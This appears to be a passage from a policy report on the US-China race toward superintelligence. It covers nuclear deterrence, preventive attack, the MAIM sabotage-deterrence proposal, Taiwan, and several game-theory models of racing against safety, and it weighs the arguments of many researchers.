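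Scharre also fears that officials who believe in a race will put weapons into service before testing them properly. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, has since told the American armed forces that "speed wins". Lawfare quotes him as saying that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter and flies like a plane. Under pressure to keep to its schedule, the programme carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so the Osprey's developers had skipped tests even without a foreign rival to beat.

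## Nuclear deterrence and the danger of a preventive attack

A country would have to overcome a nuclear arsenal to gain a decisive advantage over China or the United States. Both powers keep nuclear missiles in underground silos and on submarines, and China also moves some around on trucks, so that enough would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. Strategists call this ability to retaliate a second-strike capability. American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* explains that an aggressor has more reason to strike first if it thinks its rival lacks this capability.

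### What an arsenal protects

In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist James Fearon uses North Korea to show how well a second-strike capability protects a country. North Korea has 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have needed a powerful ally to protect it from a determined major power, but North Korea can now deter an invasion alone. The United States has thousands more warheads but still cannot make North Korea give up its own. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another.

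He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win the auction if it cares more about the outcome. Nuclear weapons therefore protect a country's survival much better than its minor interests. A country with far better AI might still seize disputed territory if its rival would not risk its own cities to keep it.

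Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, and Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told Rodriguez that AI's effect on nuclear deterrence matters more than its economic or conventional military benefits. They expect that AI won't give any country total dominance if second-strike forces survive.

### How AI might disarm a nuclear power

An attacker would have to destroy or disable nearly all of its rival's weapons before launch, intercept them afterwards, or do some of each.

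Submarines are the hardest weapons to find, because radar and light do not travel far through seawater. AI might detect their faint traces by combining signals from many sensors, and might use satellite images to track trucks that carry missiles. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale expects that AI-assisted research could make both practical. Such research could also make missiles more precise, so that a first strike would kill fewer civilians and therefore be easier for leaders to order.

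Fearon replies that the defender could use decoys to make the search much harder, keep bombers in the air, or move submarines to inland waters such as Lake Superior or Lake Qinghai, where enemy ships could not hunt them. He also cites Edward Geist, who argues that no computer could reliably combine all the sensor data that a disarming strike requires.

The strike would have to succeed almost everywhere at once. Suppose there are 100 launchers and the attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the results are independent, the chance of destroying all 100 is only 37%. Raising each chance to 99.9% still leaves about a one-in-ten chance that at least one launcher survives. Real failures would be linked, since one software fault could spoil many attacks. Fearon sees a deeper problem, which is that nobody could know these probabilities, because no country can rehearse an attack on another's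 whole arsenal. An AI could run simulations, but only the war itself would show whether their assumptions were right.

Hackers might instead stop launch orders from reaching crews. Fearon would protect command systems by disconnecting them more thoroughly from outside networks and keeping random code tables on paper. He also expects the damage to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before engineers restored communications. However, a country can count its submarines more easily than it can prove that nobody has hacked its computers. Rendall and colleagues warn that a government could enter a confrontation without knowing its systems were already compromised.

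Missile defence has to deal with decoys and with missiles that change course unpredictably. It also does nothing about bombs that arrive by other routes, such as underwater drones or smugglers. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it feared American missile defences. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* acknowledges these alternatives but points out that defences need only stop what survives a first strike. If an attack destroyed 95 of 100 missiles and defences stopped four of the other five, one would get through. Judging first strikes and missile defences separately therefore understates the danger, although a leader who expected to lose one city could easily lose several.

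AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues, against Fearon, that AI-assisted research could make a disarming strike possible by the mid-2030s. Fearon accepts that AI might improve the odds of a first strike against today's forces, but he expects the threatened country to restore its deterrent, perhaps through an expensive and dangerous arms race. Restoring it would take time, and an intelligence explosion might not leave much. But the attacker would also need time to build new sensors, missiles and interceptors, so hacking is the threat most likely to arrive before the defender can respond.

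### Means nobody can foresee

Superintelligence might disarm a nuclear power by a method nobody has thought of. Rendall and colleagues suggest that people debating whether it could do so may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Gorillas could prepare for a stronger gorilla but would never think of a rifle.

Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash the people in charge of the weapons. But he objects to arguments in which AI can do anything the laws of physics allow. No policy could protect a country from such an AI, and racing to build one would make little sense, because nobody could safely trust even their own government with it. He also thinks some limits would apply to any intelligence. If a general chose between two plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI without detailed information about the toss could not predict the result.

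The gorilla comparison is a good reason not to treat Fearon's conclusion as certain, but it gives no reason to expect that a suitable method exists, so a strategy should not rest on it. A country could win lasting dominance this way only if its AI found such a method and its leaders trusted it with millions of lives, without a realistic test and before the rival adapted.

### When fear is enough

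Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, argues in the same collection as Fearon that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for stability than what AI can actually do. If Chinese leaders wrongly believed that American AI would soon be able to locate all their missiles, they might act as though they were about to lose their deterrent. They might put the missiles on higher alert, let computers order a launch, or carry out a preventive attack, meaning an attack intended to stop a rival from becoming stronger later.

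Horowitz (2026) finds that nuclear powers seem less likely to use AI in ways that could cause rapid escalation when they are confident in their second-strike forces. China is the greater worry because its arsenal is smaller, with an estimated 600 warheads in 2025 against about 3,700 in the American stockpile. The Soviet Union set a precedent for automation by building Dead Hand, a system to help it retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders.

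Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that either country would start a preventive war. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop its development, and bombing a nuclear power's data centres would be extremely risky. But the United States risked nuclear war in 1962 to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think an attack would be especially likely if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

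China might also have better options than attacking. Mueller suggests that it could let the United States reach AGI first, steal what it could of the technology, and then try to make better use of it. An attack would destroy the research that Chinese spies were trying to copy.

In a RAND working paper, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analyse three scenarios and judge war unlikely in absolute terms. But they think a country is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one. One possible reason is that the threat is less speculative once AGI exists. The country that built it would know what its AI could do, and might also believe its new weapons protected it from retaliation.

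Winning the race may not make a country safer. A country that reached AGI six months ahead of its rival would have six months to decide whether to let the rival catch up. It would lose its monopoly if it did nothing, but to attack, it would have to trust new weapons against the rival's existing nuclear arsenal.

### Three ways to avert an attack

Mueller sorts the ways of discouraging a preventive attack into three groups.

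| Approach | What a country would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Guard, hide or duplicate its data centres so that an attack would probably fail | It pays the cost in advance, and an attacker can choose whatever remains unprotected |
| Punishment | Threaten to retaliate | The threat is less believable against small attacks, and useless if nobody can identify the attacker |
| Reassurance | Offer openness, shared technology or promises of restraint | Its rival may not believe the promises, and sharing may make the rival stronger |

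The American nuclear arsenal probably already deters a large missile attack on data centres. It is much less likely to deter a hacker who slows a training run and leaves no trace. Reassurance also matters because a desperate country may attack even when its prospects are poor, as Japan did in 1941.

These approaches can conflict. Putting a data centre under a mountain protects it from missiles, but may convince a rival that it must act before the site is finished. Mueller therefore favours measures that cause few such problems, including backup facilities and better ways of tracing cyberattacks. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI would do for its armed forces, advice that fits badly with Washington's talk of global dominance. A later paper, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), again recommends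 making the AI industry more resilient.

Sarah Kreps, also in the 2025 collection, makes the unusual argument that faster progress could make war less likely. She thinks the most dangerous period is before AGI, when neither country knows how far the other has got. Similar uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. Reaching AGI sooner would shorten the dangerous period, and governments could then use AGI to predict how a rival would react to a blockade, for example. If both countries' systems made similar forecasts, their leaders would be less likely to misread each other.

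Kreps assumes that each country can follow the other's progress through published tests, computing use and other signs. A race gives both countries reason to hide these signs, and she accepts that a country could put itself at a disadvantage by opening up alone. Her Cold War example supports openness more than speed. After 1962 the superpowers set up a hotline, watched each other with better satellites and signed arms treaties, while their weapons kept improving. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, argues in the same collection that speed is itself dangerous, because companies competing to be first cut corners on safety and security.

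### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, joined Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, in proposing a form of deterrence for superintelligence. Each country would threaten to sabotage any project that might let the other dominate it, so neither would gain by starting one. They named this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutually assured destruction.

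A country could begin by secretly interfering with its rival's training runs, then openly hack its data centres, and bomb them only as a last resort. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the two governments to discuss which projects would provoke an attack. They also propose building data centres far from cities, so that bombing one would kill fewer people, and not fortifying them too heavily.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept that MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a country following MAIM would attack first to stop a dangerous project. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr thinks this reverses the logic of the Cold War. In his view, peace lasted because neither superpower could carry out a successful first strike, while MAIM requires both to be ready to carry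 one out at any time.

*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites the sabotage of nuclear programmes in Nazi Germany, Iran and North Korea as precedents. None of them closely resembles the US-China case. Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea kept building its arsenal.

### Whether the threat would work

Each country would have to detect a dangerous project in time. Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. They might also raise a false alarm, for instance if China stockpiled chips for an ordinary cloud service. Arnold's example of a missed advance is DeepSeek's R1, which surprised senior American officials. But R1 matched something American companies could already do, so it does not show that spies would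 miss an intelligence explosion.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that fully automated AI research would need huge data centres and would probably take months or years to produce superintelligence. A project that large and slow would be easier for spies to find, but they might not be able to tell whether the AI was designing its successor or serving customers. Better spying also creates suspicion, because an agent sent to monitor a laboratory could just as easily steal from it.

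In *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute identifies a circular problem. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect threats of sabotage to help secure inspections, but a country may need inspections to know which projects to threaten.

The threshold for an attack is also unclear. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at AI research that runs without people. Laboratories are approaching this gradually, as AI writes more of their code and runs more of their experiments. No single step looks like a reason for war. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, contrast this with a nuclear missile launch, which is unmistakable.

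Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague threat can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and no rival has tested how devastating it would have to be. This comparison helps their case only a little, because everyone would notice if the power grid failed, but a company could pass the threshold for automated research without outsiders noticing, or without its own staff agreeing that it had.

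Sabotage might only delay a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so after an attack they can resume from an earlier copy. Abecassis notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably damaged only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games he describes, American and Chinese players routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects, but this only slowed the projects and never stopped them. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit hundreds of the other's AI sites without using nuclear weapons.

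Even effective sabotage might not deter a country. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Mueller, argued that a country would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well continue and hope to escape sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage would still be useful, because protecting a project takes money and effort away from research, and continuing despite repeated warnings would reveal hostile intentions. These are reasons to expect a slower race, which is a weaker claim than the original one that neither country would dare to start.

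The remaining danger is escalation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that the 2018 American nuclear policy left open a nuclear response to a damaging enough cyberattack, so China could risk nuclear war through a cyberattack alone. Arnold describes how mutual fear could make this worse. If each side expects the other to attack once it gets close to superintelligence, each has a reason to attack before that point. *Against racing to AGI* adds that better security could make the system less stable, because if hacking and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only remaining means of attack.

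Hendrycks and Khoja say most of these dangers come from racing to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. They have a point, since a government that feared defeat might attack anyway. Agreed warnings and thresholds could make such an attack less likely to come as a surprise. But announcing that sabotage is legitimate could encourage an attack that a cautious government would otherwise reject. The objections about visibility and escalation are strongest if superintelligence arrives quickly. If it arrives gradually, as Mazarr expects, there may be no single moment when either country has to choose between attacking and submitting.

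### Taiwan

Most of the TSMC factories that supply American AI companies are in Taiwan, which China claims and the United States might defend. Taiwan was a possible cause of war long before people worried about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to add to existing tensions and make a crisis there more likely to turn into war.

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan could achieve much of what sabotage is meant to achieve under MAIM, by cutting off the supply of new American chips without an attack on American soil. Export controls have the uncomfortable side effect of giving China less to lose if production of those chips stops, because it already can't buy the best ones. Losing other semiconductors would still hurt China, though.

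Attacking Taiwan, however, would be a poor way to stop an imminent superintelligence. Taiwan's factories make future chips, and the United States already has several times as many chips as China. Those chips would keep running without TSMC, and its loss could keep the American lead at its current size for a year or more. China would gain only later, if its own factories improved before other suppliers and TSMC's American plants could replace Taiwan's output. An attack makes more sense for a government that expects a long contest than for one that fears losing within months.

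Moving chip production to the United States would make Taiwan a less useful target for anyone trying to slow American AI. It might also give the United States less reason to defend the island, which could tempt China to attack for reasons unrelated to chips.

Mueller warns that in a war over Taiwan that began for other reasons, either country might attack the other's AI industry to weaken it or force concessions. AI could help China find and hit American bases in the western Pacific early in such a war, but Fearon guesses that better targeting would favour defenders overall, because an invading force has to expose itself as it advances. He also includes Taiwan among the disputes that could lead to nuclear war. That risk grows as the two sides care more about the outcome, and both would care more if they believed that the island's factories would decide who dominates the world.

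## Game models of speed against safety

The United States and China each have to decide how fast to develop AI without knowing what the other will do. Game theory is the mathematics of choices like this, where each player's result depends on what the others choose. In most models of an AI race, a country or company can either develop AI carefully or take fewer precautions to improve its chance of coming first. Researchers can use these models to study which assumptions make racing the only rational choice.

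### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

Aschenbrenner dismissed hopes for a treaty because either country could gain an enormous advantage by breaking it. He was describing a prisoner's dilemma, a game that two mathematicians at RAND devised in 1950. In the usual story, police question two suspects separately. Each suspect does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both stay silent than if they both talk. In an AI race, each country chooses between caution, which corresponds to silence, and racing, which corresponds to betrayal.

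The stag hunt, which Babic and Wong think fits AI better, has the same four outcomes, but the top two change places.

| A country's preference | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|
| Best | It races alone | Both are cautious |
| Second | Both are cautious | It races alone |
| Third | Both race | Both race |
| Worst | It is cautious alone | It is cautious alone |

The prospects for an agreement depend heavily on which game the countries are playing. In a prisoner's dilemma, a country should race whatever it expects its rival to do, so a promise of restraint is not credible unless someone can enforce it. In a stag hunt, a country should be cautious if it is confident that its rival will be cautious too. Otherwise it should race. Joint caution is a Nash equilibrium in this game, which means neither side can do better by changing its own choice alone. Joint racing is also a Nash equilibrium,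 so two countries that both want restraint can still end up racing because they don't trust each other.

### Why knowing more can raise the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known early model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working as intended and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

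The teams also have a level of enmity between 0 and 1. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 minus the enmity. At an enmity of 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams at full enmity know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.3. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, the other team could win by cutting its own to just under 0.2. It would do so because an almost 20% chance of success is better than certain defeat. To prevent this, the leader has to cut its own safety level to 0.3. The other team could then catch up only by abandoning every precaution, and would gain nothing by it. The leader wins, but with a 70% chance of disaster. With a lead of only 0.1, the chance of disaster would be 90%.

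A team that does not know where it stands has less reason to cut corners on safety, because it can't tell whether doing so would change the result. If it would have won anyway, cutting corners only makes its own AI more dangerous. The table shows the chance of disaster that the formulas give when capabilities range from 0 to 2.

| What each team knows | Two teams, full enmity | Two teams, half enmity | Five teams, full enmity |
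|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 19% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 23% | 67% |

In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI research was close to the first row, because teams knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Public tests now measure the American lead to within a few months, which moves the two countries towards the last row. The model's ranking does not always hold, though. When enmity is low and cutting corners matters more than skill, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than only their own.

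A firm may know how capable its rival is without knowing whether it has stopped development. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that keep developing a dangerous technology until each decides to stop for good. When the risk is high enough, each would rather stop, provided that the other does too. If each sees immediately when the other has stopped, both stop by a predictable point. If each finds out only after a delay, a firm that stops first falls behind while its rival keeps adding to the danger, so both may continue until there is a disaster. The same can happen if each suspects that the other would never stop. But faster news can also do harm, because each firm may then be tempted to wait for the other to stop first.

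At least two company heads have described preferences that match a stag hunt. Fudenberg and Koh quote Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January 2026 whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Amodei agreed, but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. Neither man gave anything up by saying this, so their statements are weak evidence of what they would do.

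### First place, second place and a shared cost

In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team at full enmity loses nothing by risking disaster, since defeat is equally bad. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, treat the danger as a separate cost. Two identical countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated programme, and exactly one of them reaches AGI first. The result depends on four numbers:

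- A is the value of coming first.
- B is the value of coming second, which is positive because AGI's benefits spread.
- x is the chance that a cautious country beats a racing one. It is less than 0.5. If both countries make the same choice, each has an even chance.
- c is the cost to both countries if either of them races. It covers misuse, loss of control and war.

Suppose A is 100, B is 40 and x is 0.3. If both countries are cautious, each can expect 70, the average of the values of first and second place. A country that races alone raises its chance of coming first from 50% to 70%. First place is worth 60 more than second, so those 20 percentage points are worth 12. A country therefore gains by racing alone if c is less than 12.

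In general, the game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and a stag hunt if it is less.

| What a country can expect | c = 5 | c = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 77 | 62 |
| Both are cautious | 70 | 70 |
| Both race | 65 | 50 |
| It is cautious alone | 53 | 38 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt |

If one country is already racing, both suffer the loss c whatever the other does, so the other gains 12 by racing too. Joint racing therefore remains an equilibrium however bad the catastrophe is. Even if c were 1,000, a country that was certain its rival would race would still do better by racing.

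A country does need less trust in its rival to choose caution when c is higher. When c is 20, caution gains a country 8 if its rival is also cautious and loses it 12 if the rival races, so caution is the better choice only if the country thinks its rival is more than 60% likely to be cautious. The required probability in this example is 12 divided by c, so it falls to 20% when c is 60.

The value of second place matters as much as the danger. If the second country can copy most of what the first achieves, B might be 80 instead of 40. The threshold falls from 12 to 4, so the game becomes a stag hunt even when c is only 5. But someone who expects the winner to dominate the loser would not accept that B is positive. If B were −100, the threshold would rise to 40, and both games in the table would be prisoner's dilemmas. So people who disagree about whether a lead lasts, or whether it brings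 power over other countries, also disagree about which game the countries are playing.

### When the countries choose again and again

Governments can change course every year, so Abraham and colleagues also studied a repeated game. AGI may arrive in any round, and until it does, both countries benefit from their ordinary progress in AI. They can agree to be cautious, under the threat that if either races, both will race from then on.

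In the prisoner's dilemma above, suppose c is 5 and each country earns 10 a round whether both are cautious or both race. If AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, a country that breaks the agreement has only a small chance of reaching it before its rival responds. Breaking the agreement is worthwhile only if racing alone earns more than about 14 in that first round, so the threat of a response can keep both countries cautious even though they would race if there were only one round.

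If AGI has a 50% chance of arriving in each round, the threat is much weaker. A country then gains by breaking the agreement if racing alone yields more than 8, which is less than the 10 it would get by complying. Restraint therefore becomes harder to maintain as AGI seems closer. This supports Aschenbrenner's fear that an agreement would be unstable around the arrival of superintelligence, but it is also an argument for reaching one early.

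The threat of punishment fails if the countries know which round will be the last. They would race in that round because no punishment could follow. They would then have no reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round. The threat also fails if neither country can tell when the other has begun to race.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, is more pessimistic about repetition. In Root's first model, the United States and China would get the most economic growth by cooperating, but the equilibrium is for each to sabotage the other. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or the option of striking first makes the competition worse. Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes dangers that build up over time, such as misuse and misaligned AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors want the threat of sabotage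 to keep both countries from racing, whereas in Root's first model the countries do sabotage each other.

### A leader and a country behind

The RAND models by Abraham and colleagues treat the two countries as equals, although the United States has several times as much compute as China. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) lets one country be ahead. Each country can race or pause. The model assumes a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing country wins, a figure based on expert surveys. A country that pauses creates no risk but can still win, so "pausing" is closer to running a slow, completely safe programme than to halting.

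In the model, a safe victory is worth 1, and the loss from a catastrophe is measured relative to that. The model has four possible results, depending on the size of this loss and the gap between the countries.

| Result | What the leader does | What the country behind does |
|---|---|---|
| Preemption | Races | Races |
| Trust | Pauses if it expects the other to pause | Pauses if it expects the other to pause |
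| Subversion | Pauses | Races |
| Safe Harmony | Pauses | Pauses |

Roussel and colleagues model a case in which the countries are equal, the winner takes everything and small differences in capability matter a lot. With their settings for this case, their formulas imply that both countries race if catastrophe is less than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, whether they race or pause depends on trust. Above 8.9, each country pauses whatever the other does. If the winner's advantage is 30% smaller, the point at which trust is enough for both to pause falls from about 1.6 to about 0.8.

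Now suppose one country is far enough ahead to have an 88% chance of winning if both pause, and catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe victory is good. The country behind would probably lose if both paused, so it has little to protect. Racing can raise its chance of winning from 12% to 38%, and its expected payoff from 0.12 to 0.21 even after subtracting the risk of catastrophe.

The leader, by contrast, does better by pausing when its rival races. Its chance of winning falls to 62%, but its expected payoff is 0.51, compared with 0.45 if both race. The leader would probably win if both raced, so most of the danger would come from its own carelessness.

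A large lead could therefore let the United States slow down, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner hope, but also give China a reason to take more risks. A gap can also make it easier for both countries to pause. With this gap, the country behind pauses once catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good. The leader pauses in any case, so the two countries don't need to trust each other. Equal countries pause only once catastrophe is 8.9 times as bad as a safe victory is good.

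An experiment gives some evidence that falling behind makes people reckless. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired more than 300 people for a repeated race. In each round, a safe choice moved a player forward one step and an unsafe choice moved them one and a half. Unsafe choices also paid more immediately, but they increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

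Players behaved about as unsafely when the maximum was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. They were more likely to choose the unsafe option when their opponent had just done so and, to a lesser extent, when they were behind. But Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns only after their preregistered predictions had failed. The setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment shows how people respond to competition but not to a shared danger.

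Roussel and colleagues believe the conditions for a mutual pause may be closer to being met than people assume, because fear of losing control of AI is growing. Two of the paper's seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The paper's evidence includes open letters, opinion polls and international summits between 2023 and 2025. Much of it shows what Western experts and the American public think, which is a poor guide to how Xi or Trump would weigh a catastrophe against a victory.

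### How likely a catastrophe has to be

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post by a philosophy teacher on the forum LessWrong, reduces the choice of whether to build superintelligence to one threshold. If neither country builds it, nothing changes. If one country builds it and keeps control of its AI, that country gains W. If it loses control, which has probability q, both countries lose D.

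A country that races alone can expect (1 − q)W − qD, where q is the probability of catastrophe, W is the value of victory and D is the harm from catastrophe. Joint restraint is worth zero. If q is greater than W/(W + D), racing alone is worse than joint restraint and the game is a stag hunt. This threshold is 50% if catastrophe is as bad as victory is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. According to the post, Amodei and Musk have both put the danger at 10% or more.

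The post is a reply to Hunter Ash, who argued that AGI is unlike nuclear weapons because building it and using it are the same act. A country can keep nuclear weapons in reserve to deter an attack, but it has already lost if its rival secretly builds an AGI that works. Ash concluded that restraint makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50%.

The post's answer to Ash, that the harm from losing does not appear in the threshold, is correct but incomplete, because that harm affects how much a country must trust its rival before it should hold back. Suppose victory has a payoff of 10, catastrophe has a payoff of −90, and the chance of catastrophe is 20%, which makes the game a stag hunt. If losing has a payoff of −10, a country should hold back if it is at least 44% confident that its rival will too. If losing has a payoff of −30, it needs to be at least 62% confident. A government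 that is very afraid of losing may therefore race even in a stag hunt.

Commenters on the post also questioned how leaders would value victory. One pointed out that a successful superintelligence might let someone live for a very long time instead of dying of old age. Someone who thinks this way may consider winning nearly as good as catastrophe is bad, which would raise the threshold towards 50%.

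All these models make speed an all-or-nothing choice except the one by Armstrong and colleagues, and even there teams choose only once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety research, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. Firms can race or pace themselves by advancing only as fast as safety research does.

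Suppose racing raises a firm's profits by 20% a year, a rival that races lowers them by 10%, and safety research moves at half the speed of a race. If both firms race, their profits grow by 10% a year. If both pace themselves to match safety research, their profits grow by 5%. When the yearly risk of disaster is constant and below 5%, the extra growth is worth the danger, and both firms race. Between 5% and 10%, either racing or pacing can be an equilibrium. Above 10%, a leading firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival keeps racing, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

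The last result differs from that of the model by Abraham and colleagues, in which both sides racing is always an equilibrium and one side's caution does not reduce the danger once its rival is racing. In the model by Fudenberg and Koh, the danger depends on the most advanced AI, so a leader that slows down makes both firms safer. The case for a leading country to slow down unilaterally depends heavily on which assumption is closer to the truth.

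Hidden progress makes pacing harder. If companies keep new models private for months, one of them can race unnoticed and build a lead before its rivals respond. In the middle range of risk, pacing may then work only if rivals find out soon enough. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models, such as those Amodei has proposed, would shorten the delay. Fudenberg and Koh built their game model for companies but think it may also apply to the United States and China.

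### What the models cannot settle

Every game model assumes payoffs, and some assumptions determine the result in advance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) calls the arms race a prisoner's dilemma and measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's. The formula leaves out catastrophe, so a country that slows down to be safer loses capability and gains nothing. It will therefore always race. The model shows what governments would do if they cared only about relative power, but it is not evidence that they do.

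Small changes can also produce a different game. Abraham and colleagues assume that the danger is the same whether one country races or both do. Suppose instead that the danger subtracts 5 points if one country races and 20 if both do. With the other numbers unchanged, a country gets 77 for racing alone, 70 if both are cautious, 53 for being cautious alone and 50 if both race. It should now hold back if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this chicken, after the contest in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. Each country then has a reason to declare publicly that it will never slow down, in the hope that the other will.

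Most of the models have only two players. Rendall and colleagues warn that the least cautious developers could determine the outcome for everyone, and cite a survey that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries in 2020, some run by people who dismissed safety concerns. Few of those programmes could afford to train a frontier model today, so there are far fewer serious competitors, but still more than two.

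*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. The more firms there are, the more each devotes to speed. Above a certain number, they race even though they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Wioletta Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it might as well try to win. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. When there are few firms, it can also make AGI safer, because they have more to put into precautions.

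Models in which countries make the decisions can miss competition between companies in the same country. Abraham and colleagues assume that governments direct their companies, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another as well as with China. The two governments could be playing a stag hunt while American companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. A company has less reason for caution than a country, because it can lose only its own business and does not bear the harm to everyone else. An agreement between the two governments would therefore slow the race only if each could also restrain its own companies.

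Leaders act on their beliefs about the payoffs, and the two governments may believe different things. If only one of them thinks the danger is small, that can still make both countries race. Suppose American leaders think c is 5 while Chinese leaders think it is 20. The Americans will race whatever China does. The Chinese would prefer joint caution, but if they know what the Americans think, they will expect them to race. The Chinese then expect 50 from racing and 38 from being cautious alone, so they race too.

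It is hard to infer from governments' behaviour how dangerous they believe AI to be. Tan's *The Suicide Region* asks why the United States and China are increasing their investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe, when standard investment theory predicts that people will wait if the uncertainty is extreme. Tan argues that they are competing to move first. But a government that raced because it thought the danger was small would behave in much the same way as one that feared catastrophe and did not trust its rival. Better evidence of the danger might persuade the first government to slow down, while the second would need reassurance about its rival.

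## The argument that a race to superintelligence defeats itself

Most critics of the race dispute its supporters' beliefs about AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept those beliefs and argue that they are good reasons not to race. If superintelligence would let one country overpower all the others, trying to build it first could start a war, produce an AI that nobody can control, or destroy the democracy that the winner wanted to protect.

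### The racers' own assumptions

The argument starts from two assumptions that Katzke and Futerman find in the case for racing. One is that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage to the first country that built it. To do that, it would have to make the country much stronger very suddenly, since rivals could match a gradual improvement or intervene before it went too far. It would also have to overcome nuclear deterrence.

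The other assumption is that governments understand all this and act rationally to survive. A government that had never thought about superintelligence, or did not mind being at a rival's mercy, would have no reason to race for it.

Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who uses these assumptions to justify a race must also accept their other implications. They do not claim that either assumption is true, so Fearon's doubts that AI could disarm a nuclear power do not refute their argument. If he is right, a race would avoid some of its dangers, but winning it would not bring the military advantage that was supposed to justify it.

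### Three barriers to victory

The country in the lead would first have to avoid a war. If American superintelligence would leave China defenceless, a rational and well-informed Chinese government might attack the project before the Americans finished it. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways around this:

- China might not realise what superintelligence could do, but then the United States would have nobody to race against.
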